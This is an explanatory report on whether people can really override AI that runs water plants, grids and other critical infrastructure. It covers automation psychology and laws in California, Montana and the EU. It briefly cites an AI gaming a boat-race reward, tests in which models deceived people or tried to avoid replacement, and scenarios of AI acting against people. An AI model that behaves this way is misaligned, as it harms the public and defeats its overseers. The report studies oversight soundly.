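# Human override of AI in critical infrastructure: the skills and attention it requires

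## What a human override is and why people propose requiring one

A human override is a person's power to reject, stop or replace an automated system's action while the system is running. It matters most in critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water, transport and chemical plants, whose failure would seriously harm public health, safety or the economy. Operators of these systems have relied on automatic control for decades. Some now also let AI choose the settings, and lawmakers, security agencies and writers on AI safety have proposed that people keep the power to overrule it. This proposal assumes that someone will notice a fault, understand it and still know how to do the work. Whether that is true depends mostly on people, and psychologists were studying the question long before control rooms used machine learning.

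### From a sensor to a dosing pump

The Hwaseong water treatment plant in South Korea can treat 260,000 cubic metres of water a day. K-water, the state water company, piloted AI control there from January 2021 to April 2022 and has since put it into full operation. The plant has 25 employees, who work two shifts in teams of four, according to A1-HRD (2025), a network of Asian water utilities whose members toured the plant in October 2024.

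When heavy rain washed mud into the plant's source water, an operator used to test a sample in the laboratory, compare the result with a table of past results, and set by hand the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes fine particles clump together and sink (Shin, 2025, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*). Responding to a sudden change took more than half an hour. Now sensors report the water's temperature, acidity, conductivity and turbidity (cloudiness) in real time. Software assigns the water to one of ten types, and a model for those conditions, such as heavy rainfall, predicts the dose. The dosing equipment adjusts, and the calculation repeats with new readings every one to five minutes. The models are not chatbots but fairly ordinary machine learning, such as random forests, trained on one to three years of the plant's records.

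Several layers of operational technology, meaning computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, sit between a sensor and a pump. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes their usual order. The bottom layer consists of field devices, which are the sensors and the valves, pumps or circuit breakers that act on the physical world. The next layer consists of local controllers, small industrial computers that each regulate one part of the process, for example by holding a pump at a given flow. Above them is the supervisory system, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers readings from across the plant and sends settings back down. The operator views this system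 on a screen. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* places the AI at about the supervisory level. The sensors feed SCADA, and the AI computes control values from the data and then operates the equipment.

Plants with dangerous processes usually also have a safety instrumented system, which is separate automatic equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when pressure, temperature or another physical quantity crosses a limit. It is not a human override, since nobody has to do anything. It would also miss many AI errors. For example, a coagulant dose can be within the pump's range but wrong for that day's water, and it would not trip the system. Shin does not describe a safety instrumented system at Hwaseong or how the four people on shift would take back control of the dosing.

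### Four arrangements

"Human control" can refer to any of four arrangements, and they make very different demands on staff.

A person can approve each action. For example, the AI proposes a dose, and nothing happens until an operator accepts it. A step that an automated system cannot pass until a person acts is called a human chokepoint. SK ecoplant, a South Korean environmental company, used to work in roughly this way, with its AI suggesting settings and the facility's staff deciding. The company then announced that the AI would choose and carry out the settings without operator intervention, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. The change is understandable because, at Hwaseong's pace, a person who had to approve every new value would face 12 to 60 decisions an hour for dosing alone. The AI runs eight processes,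 so the total would be 96 to 480 if they all kept that pace.

A person can instead watch while the AI acts, and step in when something looks wrong. Hwaseong seems close to this, since the visitors from A1-HRD noted that people have little part in setting the dose. What separates watching from approving is what happens when the person does nothing. Under approval the plant waits, which is a nuisance and sometimes a danger. Under watching the AI carries on, right or wrong. (An approver who accepts everything without reading it has in effect become a watcher, whatever the procedure manual calls the job.)

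A person can override an AI by switching it off. The operator needs to understand less to do this, because they only have to judge that the AI is doing worse than whatever would replace it. But something has to replace it, unless the process can safely stop. A waterworks can stop for as long as its tanks of treated water last. Stopping a power grid causes the blackout its operators were trying to prevent, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

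The remaining arrangement is manual fallback, in which people run the system by hand or with older automation after someone has switched the AI off. It may last an hour or, after a cyberattack, weeks. At Hwaseong, teams of four would go back to using laboratory samples and the reference table for however many of the eight processes the fault had affected.

### Why people want to require it

The reasons on offer do not all point to the same arrangement.

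The plainest reason to require an override is that AI makes mistakes in conditions it has not met before. A model trained on three years of records has data from only three rainy seasons. CISA warns of model drift, a loss of accuracy as new data cease to resemble the training data, which a change in the production process can cause. An operator may not have met the new conditions either, but can smell the water, phone a plant upstream or run a fresh test. K-water would presumably reply that people make mistakes too, and Shin promises "zero human error". That is trivially true, since someone who does not set the dose cannot set it wrongly, but it leaves open how often the AI sets it wrongly. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a promotional case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, credits the system with ending reliance on manual intervention during crises,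 which is when advocates of an override most want a person who can intervene.

Another reason to require an override is the risk of cyberattack. An intruder can tamper with the AI's data, its model or the software around it, so that it produces harmful settings or bypasses safety measures. Staff can limit the damage if they can take the AI out of the process. This risk favours manual fallback over watching the AI, because an intruder who has falsified the AI's readings may well have falsified the operator's screen too.

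Another reason people propose requiring an override is accountability. The joint guidance states that people are ultimately responsible for physical safety, and many would agree that someone should be accountable if a water supply is poisoned. When the AI sets the dose and the operator only supervises, it can be unclear whether the operator, the employer or the software vendor is responsible. Naming a responsible person settles that on paper, but if that person could not have changed the outcome, it gives the plant someone to blame without improving safety.

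Some writers on AI safety also fear that a very capable AI might pursue goals nobody intended and suddenly act against people, perhaps after a period of deception. On this view, people would need power and water to resist or recover. A country that cannot run its grid without AI cannot easily turn the AI off. Of the reasons for requiring an override, this one demands the most, because the override would have to work against a system that was trying to defeat it.

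*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any such revolt, and without any AI seeking power, if firms and governments just follow their incentives. In the paper's account, economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes people can live with because people influence them. Some of that influence is deliberate, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The rest comes from being indispensable. A government that depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Losses of influence in one system spread to the others, as when economic power brings influence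 over policy. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, which the paper counts as an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit and his co-authors write about whole societies, but two of their mechanisms also apply in a control room. The first is competition, in which they expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that give it up. K-water has a public mission and hardly competes in this way, so the pressure should be weaker there. It does face pressure on costs, and it presents its AI plants as a way to comply with a policy of freezing tap water rates. Shin puts the savings at $6.79 million a year, and the largest item, $3.15 million, comes from replacing inspections that relied on staff. K-water (2025) lists the stepwise expansion of unmanned autonomous operation among the aims of its AI strategy. The second mechanism, which Kulveit and his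 co-authors call anticipatory disinvestment, begins when people expect machines to take over a task. Employers then stop paying to teach it and workers stop learning it, sometimes years before the machine is ready.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as small disruptions that accumulate and weaken a system's resilience until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. This description fits infrastructure rather well. At a waterworks, for example, every indicator might improve for years before a flood comes and nobody can set a chemical dose by hand.

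*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A bad enough outage might interrupt that progress by prompting regulators to put people back. Even someone who accepts the whole argument need not conclude that an override rule is the answer. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their remedies, but they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it. A company can get around an override rule legally by keeping an operator at the screen, as the law demands, while letting everything that made the operator useful lapse.

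### Five requirements for a working override

An override works only if a person notices the fault, understands it, and has the authority, skill, and time to act. Suppose that during the storm a dirty turbidity sensor at Hwaseong reads too low, making the water seem clearer than it is, and the AI doses too little coagulant.

The operator may see nothing odd in the dose, because it matches the reading on the screen. The visible sign comes later, when water leaves the settling basins cloudier than it should. The operator has to notice the cloudiness reading among many others and work out what it means. A blocked dosing line or a failed stirrer could produce the same cloudiness, and an operator who suspects the stirrer will send a mechanic to the wrong machine. Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

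Authority is easy to overlook because most job descriptions grant it. In practice, an operator has it only if they can take over the dosing at three in the morning without calling a manager, and without being reprimanded if the AI turns out to have been right. Skill means being able to test the water, choose a dose and adjust it as results come in.

As for time, the whole sequence has to fit into the interval between the fault and the harm:

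*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until harm*

Operators at a waterworks may have hours to override an AI before its error causes harm. In other systems they have only seconds, which is too little time for even a highly skilled operator to intervene.

An override needs all five requirements to hold at once, so even moderate weakness in each can make it fail often. As an illustration, if each requirement held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the override would succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Someone who has lost practice will probably be both slow to diagnose a problem and clumsy in responding to it, so the failures will tend to occur together.

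### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why automation itself undermines these requirements. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had process plants and aircraft cockpits in mind.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argues that the designer sees the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving the operator only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

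Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects, and makes the process swing around its target. This skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may now perform like a novice. Takeovers also happen when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average.

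An override also requires knowledge, which Bainbridge divides into two kinds. The first is knowledge of how the plant behaves in general. Operators learn this by controlling the plant and seeing the results, and they don't retain it from classroom teaching alone. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would have no chance to acquire. The second is knowledge of what the plant is doing at the moment, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Somebody who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

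Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Experiments had shown by 1950 that people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is too late to correct. The operator is also supposed to check a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator. If the machine weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, people cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

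That last difficulty has probably grown. In 1983 the computer followed rules written by an engineer, which someone could trace given enough time, but a model that learned its doses from past records has no such list of rules. Bainbridge suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Hwaseong's ten water types help a little with this, since an operator can at least check whether "heavy rainfall" matches the weather.

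In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies on her list persist. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) report from the research literature that higher levels of automation reduce people's workload but risk lowering their situation awareness and making them more likely to miss failures.

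Four terms for the human side of the problem are easily confused. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals as time on watch increases. It sets in within a single shift, even if the person distrusts the machine. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Even an alert operator can be complacent. Someone who seldom checks a system that hardly ever fails may be acting sensibly, so diagnosing complacency requires knowing the failure rate. Automation bias means following an automated system's wrong advice or missing what it fails to flag. It concerns how people use the machine's output when they make a decision, and it can affect someone who is looking directly at the evidence. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine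 now does the work that exercised it. It takes months or years, and a rest break does not reverse it.

Bainbridge did not think automation was a mistake. Her remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If that response can't be made reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For slower failures, people need practice. She proposed that operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift or, if managers dismiss that idea, train on simulators. Some professions have since adopted a recent-practice requirement, under which people must have done a task a set number of times within a recent period to stay qualified.

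Practice also solved a morale problem. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators had the skill and evidently wanted to use it, but they weren't allowed to. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted trainees to learn general strategies for solving problems as well as set responses. The better an automated system works, the less often its operators practise on real faults, and the more their employer may have to spend on training them to handle its failures.

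## Laws and official guidance on human control of AI in infrastructure

Four texts deal directly with who must be able to overrule AI in infrastructure: a California bill, a Montana law, the European Union's AI Act, and guidance that CISA and partner agencies published in December 2025. As of December 2026, only the Montana law imposes a binding duty that already applies, which is to write a policy. California's bill passed the Senate but stalled in an Assembly committee, the EU has postponed its rules to December 2027, and the guidance is voluntary.

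### California: approval before action, with an exception

When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025, it did little more than state the intent that AI should not make or carry out plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight. The last version, of 17 July 2025, is much more specific. According to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), a public record of the bill and its drafts, this version covered any state agency that uses AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. A person would have had to monitor the AI in real time, and to review and approve any plan or action the AI proposed before it took effect. The approval requirement is a human chokepoint in the strict sense.

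The approval duty had an exception. If the agency's oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI system's operation, the agency would review the AI's actions periodically instead. A spring draft had excused only existing automated systems, and only where waiting for a person would cause an immediate, destabilising pause. The July wording also covered new systems, based the exception on disruption to the AI rather than to the infrastructure, and left the decision to the agency's own employees.

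Some exception to prior approval was probably unavoidable, because nobody can approve every change of a traffic light. Caltrans, the state transport department, has AI adjusting traffic signals in pilot corridors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators. At Hwaseong, where full approval could mean hundreds of decisions an hour, the staff would surely have called it disruptive too. The fastest systems, whose errors do harm soonest, would therefore have been the most likely to be exempt from prior approval. The bill set no interval for the periodic reviews, and a monthly review of dosing records would come too late to correct a wrong dose that night. The duty to monitor in real time would have remained, but the bill did not require that the person monitoring be able to stop the AI, or that anyone be able to run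 the system without it.

Each agency would have had to designate at least one employee to administer the arrangement and take an annual course in "AI safety protocols and risk management techniques". Someone else, with no required training, could have watched the screen. The course would not have had to cover the plant itself, including manual tasks such as opening a sluice gate.

The bill also applied only to state agencies. A private electricity company or a city waterworks would have fallen outside it, however much AI it used. Even among state agencies, coverage would have depended on their recognising what they had. The committee's analysis mentions a survey in which the Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems. All 198 that replied reported having none, which the committee found hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in the agencies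 that manage infrastructure. (The survey's definition centred on decisions about matters such as housing, credit and health care, so some of those answers may have been technically correct.)

The earlier drafts were stronger because they would have required reports of "AI adverse events", including any system failure that needed manual intervention to prevent harm or restore service. Each report had to describe, as far as was known, how well human oversight had worked in detecting or preventing the incident. This was the provision most likely to show whether the state's overseers caught anything. Industry groups led by TechNet objected that the reports would expose confidential information, and McNerney removed the requirement, partly because it might conflict with other bills.

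The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 3 June 2025, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 15–0 in July. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills cost, held it in committee on 13 August 2026, six weeks after agencies were supposed to comply. The bill's history lists no reason, but cost may have been a factor. The Department of Technology expected to spend $1.8 million in the first year and the Office of Emergency Services $4.6 million, and legislative staff thought the total across all agencies might reach tens of millions a year. The 2025–2026 session has since ended, so supporters would need a new bill.

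### Montana: from a shutdown duty to a written policy

Montana's rule is part of SB 212, the Right to Compute Act, whose purpose is to limit the state's power to restrict the private ownership and use of computing resources. Senator Zolnikov's original text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), required anyone who used AI to control a critical infrastructure facility, in whole or in part, to be able to disable the AI's control and revert to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to adopt a policy with a fallback mechanism that would keep the facility running without the AI, and to review and test that policy every year.

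A court could have given the vague word "reasonable" a more specific meaning. A company would find it hard to defend a takeover that took longer than a fault takes to cause harm, so "reasonable" could have meant hours at a waterworks and far less on a power grid. Some companies would also have learned from the required tests that they could no longer do what their policy promised.

The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the organisation using the AI to develop a risk management policy "after deploying the system". It sets no deadline, so a waterworks could start running its AI and write the policy some time later. The policy must be reasonable and must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan that the organisation has prepared under federal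 requirements is enough. The policy may include a shutdown procedure and a yearly drill, but the section requires neither. News reports and bill trackers that say Montana requires a shutdown procedure are describing the bill as introduced, and the enacted law dropped that requirement.

The Montana Legislature's final text also narrowed the range of systems covered. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. It exempts AI intended for "a narrow procedural task", and a company might argue that setting a chemical dose every few minutes is such a task. The introduced bill listed returning AI-controlled infrastructure to human control among the interests strong enough for the state to restrict someone's computing. The enacted version instead lists ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy.

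### The European Union: detailed duties for a narrow group of systems

The EU's AI Act applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure itself or people's health and safety. An AI system that operates the infrastructure is not necessarily a safety component.

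The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law of July 2026, narrowed the term further. Under this law, a system has a safety function if its provider, the company that develops it, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for purposes such as optimising performance, making a service more efficient or automating tasks. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, adds that a system still falls under the term if its failure would endanger health and safety.

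If a European waterworks installed AI like Hwaseong's, the vendor would probably sell it as a way to save chemicals and labour. That sounds like optimisation and automation, but a wrong dose could endanger health by sending badly treated water towards people's taps. Lawyers could argue it either way, and the draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* do not settle it. They include AI that adjusts traffic lights and an AI pressure sensor in a water network, but exclude AI that forecasts electricity demand. They also exclude AI that forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that errors in those forecasts could affect grid stability, but considers the link to any harm not direct enough.

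The Commission's draft treats software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not when it flags anomalies for a human operator to check. Few control rooms could tell those two uses apart. The operator's presence is part of the reason for treating the second use as low-risk, so a human check helps exempt the system from the rules that would have required the human to be competent. The draft makes a similar argument about software that warns of coming outages. It correctly notes that a false warning does not cause an outage, but automation bias also includes missing what the system fails to flag, and an operator who has come to rely on the warnings may not notice an outage that arrives without one.

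For systems that do count as high-risk, the Act comes closer than the other texts to describing a working override. Article 14 covers how providers design the system and what they supply with it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

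Two of these provisions may be less effective than they appear. A power grid cannot be safely halted, and Article 14 does not require any person or system to be ready to take over from the AI. Operators who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this problem between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but it does not decide how many screens one person watches on a night shift.

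Those decisions belong to the deployer, whose duties are in Article 26. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty to suspend gives an operator some protection against a manager who would rather keep the AI running. The word "necessary" is vague, so one company could take it to mean that staff can read the AI's display, and another that they can run the plant without it. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum amount of practice.

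The July 2026 law also postponed these duties for the infrastructure systems described above, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. The Parliament and Council attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that will check compliance. According to Orrick, systems on the market before December 2027 will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company that installs its dosing AI in 2027 and never substantially modifies it might therefore never have to meet Article 14 for that system. The law also softened a more general duty on staff knowledge. Employers who use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently,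 but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

### Voluntary guidance from security agencies

CISA and its partners wrote their guidance for the people who run the equipment, and it is the most practical of the four texts. Theirs is also the only text to warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails or is unavailable. They also warn that staff may misread the AI's output or be unable to troubleshoot it.

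The agencies also warn about cognitive load, the amount a person has to take in and think about at once. False alarms from AI distract operators and can lead them to make errors. The agencies advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. To see why, suppose a fault is present in one reading out of 1,000, and the AI catches every fault but also raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy readings. Although the AI is right on 99% of readings, the operator gets about ten false alarms for every real one and could reasonably start to ignore them all.

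The guidance recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. In the example of the dirty turbidity sensor at Hwaseong, a cloudy jar of water would reveal the fault, but only if someone had a reason to take a sample.

The guidance also recommends that owners set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit. An agreed threshold takes some pressure off operators, who no longer have to defend a personal judgement that the AI is performing badly. Under the guidance, owners should also have failsafe mechanisms that return each process to traditional automation or manual operation, include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their incident plans, and negotiate contracts that let them switch AI features off. CISA and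 its partners advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. They add that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them, which is a fairly serious limit on what a person in the loop can prevent.

The document states that all actions under it are voluntary, so an owner who ignores its advice on skills faces no penalty under the guidance itself. However, a lawyer might later present the document in court as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

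The table shows what each text would ensure if everyone followed it exactly. Montana appears twice because the two versions of its text differ so much.

| Text | Whom it binds | What the person must be able to do | Skill required | Time limit or practical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 833, July 2025 version (not enacted) | State agencies using AI to run or oversee critical infrastructure | Monitor in real time and approve actions beforehand, or review them periodically | Annual AI safety course for at least one designated employee | Neither; an annual assessment |
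| Montana SB 212 as introduced | Anyone using AI to control a critical infrastructure facility | Disable the AI, return to human control and keep the facility running | None stated | Takeover within a "reasonable" time; annual review and testing of the fallback policy |
| Montana SB 212 as enacted | Organisations whose "critical" AI controls such a facility | Nothing specified; the organisation writes a policy | None | Neither |
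| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and safely stop the AI | "Necessary" competence and training | Neither |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Nobody | Check output against other evidence, bypass the AI, return to older automation or manual control | Manual skills and AI fundamentals, as advice | No time limit; each owner sets thresholds for leaving AI control |

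### The case for requiring a person

Supporters of these rules can point out that the alternative is usually no rule. McNerney argued that agencies had no common approach to oversight, so safety practice varied between vital sectors. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, wrote in support of SB 833 that trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure, and that even a near miss could cost far more than the bill. This is plausible. If the requirement cost California $30 million a year, which is within the staff's rough estimate, preventing one $600 million disaster every 20 years would cover the cost.

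The Assembly's privacy committee added a reason specific to AI: a system can pursue its goal in ways its designers never intended. It cited a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which learned to circle a harbour and crash into other boats because that scored more than finishing the race. It also cited tests in which AI models deceived a person or tried to avoid being replaced. A person who sees a bizarre proposal can refuse it without knowing what went wrong, even when designers could not have written a safety limit for it because nobody had imagined the strategy.

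An overseer does not have to be very good to be useful. Someone who caught only four in ten of an AI's harmful actions before approving them would still prevent 40% of the harm, provided that the company did not drop other safeguards because it had an approver. A legal duty also protects the overseer's job. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people closely involved to be at a competitive disadvantage, and a rule that binds every firm removes much of that disadvantage. Regulators can raise the standard of competence later, but this will be harder if the jobs no longer exist and nobody remembers the work.

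### Responsibility without the ability to act

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that lawmakers require human oversight without evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them. When people can't, he argued, the requirement does harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case.

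This directly answers the claim that a mediocre overseer is better than none. The 40% in that example depends on the company keeping its other safeguards, and Green argues that having an overseer encourages people to relax them. Which effect is larger will vary from plant to plant. The EU's draft examples suggest that his worry is realistic, because in them, an operator's checks are a reason to apply fewer rules. SB 833 would have required an annual assessment of the AI's performance and the agency's compliance, but no test of whether the overseers could spot a bad proposal.

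Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), a researcher on automation and society, used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for an accident they had little control over. The operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article for the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Nanda Min Htin applies the idea to the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The car had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Although the driver was plainly inattentive, Uber had given one person the job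 of watching a mostly reliable machine, which experiments have long found people do poorly.

Htin's own argument concerns negligence, the branch of law under which people who fail to take reasonable care must pay for the harm. American courts sometimes decide what is reasonable with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution for which

*B < P × L*

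where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a waterworks faces a 1 in 500 chance each year that an AI fault will catch its staff unprepared and cause $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If a yearly manual drill costs $40,000 and would prevent the damage, skipping it is negligent.

According to Htin, the formula fails when the precaution is human oversight of AI. If a hospital uses AI because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, the doctor cannot verify the result, and *B* approaches infinity. Courts are then tempted to assume that if harm occurred, someone must have been careless. On this view, a law that requires people to do something they cannot reliably do makes a breach of duty inevitable.

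That argument is stronger for scans than for waterworks. A waterworks operator may not know why the AI chose a dose but can measure how cloudy the water is an hour later. Where the result is measurable and there is still time to correct it, *B* is the modest burden of running a test. Oversight becomes impossible in Htin's sense when the harm occurs before the result can be measured, or when the only measurement comes from the system the operator is trying to check.

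Htin criticises both SB 833 and the EU's Article 14 for requiring people to oversee AI without ensuring that they are able to. This seems right about SB 833 but too harsh on the EU, whose Article 26 does require competence, authority and support, though loosely. He proposes defining the precautions in advance. Organisations that use AI would have to design the work around what people can do, in some cases by making staff reason through a decision before they see the AI's answer. They would also have to train staff on how the system fails, as US rules on automatic train control already require. Developers whose AI caused an unexplained harm would be presumed negligent unless they could show that they had followed a recognised standard. Both groups would monitor their systems after release and report failures, which is roughly what SB 833 required before the July amendments.

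### What effective oversight would involve

Given these criticisms, lawmakers need a way to tell real oversight from oversight in name only. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, proposes one. Its 20 authors include psychologists, computer scientists and the legal scholar Johann Laux. They agree with Green that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and with Elish that overseers can become scapegoats. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity and consider it effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a qualified person at a screen is not enough by itself.

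They distinguish three ways a person overseeing AI can be effective, in increasing order of difficulty. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection means spotting inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. In what they call synergy, the person corrects the AI when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, so that the two together may do better than either alone. A law on overrides ought to specify which of these it requires. A handover at a waterworks requires people who can dose chemicals by hand, whereas an approver under SB 833 would mainly have needed to recognise a bad proposal.

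Their five preconditions resemble the requirements for a working override set out earlier, but are divided differently. Three concern monitoring. The relevant information has to be available in time, and the overseer has to detect it among everything else and interpret it correctly. Availability is separate from detection because even an alert operator cannot detect information that the screen does not show. The other two concern intervention. The overseer must be capable of acting, which requires willingness, authority, skill and an understanding of the situation. An intervention must also be feasible, meaning that it exists, suits the situation and does not take too long or cause worse disruption than the fault.

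Of the items on this list, Article 14 covers information and its interpretation fairly well, and Article 26 covers much of capability. The joint guidance, which is voluntary, adds independent evidence. The texts cover feasibility least. None of those in force or due to take effect requires an organisation to show that its staff can intervene before the damage occurs. A law could require this, and rules for nuclear reactor operators already require both tests and recent practice.

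Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight needs several layers. In the real-time layer, someone stops or corrects an individual output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, developers or managers review performance over weeks and may retrain the AI or change how people work with it. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. An agency that used SB 833's exception to replace approval with periodic review would move part of its human control from the real-time layer to the systemic one. That can be a sensible choice for a system too fast to supervise, but periodic review would protect the water supply only in later weeks, so the agency would need automatic limits to prevent immediate harm.

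The framework has not yet been shown to work. The paper turns it into a template and fills it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The exercise was useful in the hiring case, where it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. But the paper does not measure whether any of the four became safer, which is its own test of effectiveness. It also acknowledges that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting AI agents, which might need built-in restrictions before deployment. It leaves open what to do where meaningful oversight is impossible, though Bainbridge's answer for the worst cases was that the plant should not be built.

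Compliance is also difficult to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines this problem for Article 14, whose requirements include states of mind, such as remaining aware of a tendency to trust the AI too much. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button works, but to learn whether the operator would press it at the right moment, the inspector would have to stage a fault, preferably without warning. That would be risky at a plant that supplies a city with water. A simulator would be safer, but it has the limits Bainbridge pointed out.

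Gaube and her co-authors describe a further dilemma, which is that using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. An inspection on a single day would not reveal this erosion. They call for deliberate investment in training and in maintaining skills over the long term, but don't say how much. CISA and its partners are more hopeful that keeping people involved in decisions will itself maintain their training. That probably depends on how they are involved. A dam operator who approved every gate movement for five years would get plenty of practice judging proposals, but might never work out a gate setting unaided in that time.

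## AI in plant and grid control today, and a proposed test of running without it

AI now controls valves directly in at least one chemical plant, while in grid control rooms it mostly gives advice. Operators can override bad advice by not following it, but if they switch off an AI controller, they have to take over its work.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, reports that its AI controller ran part of a distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

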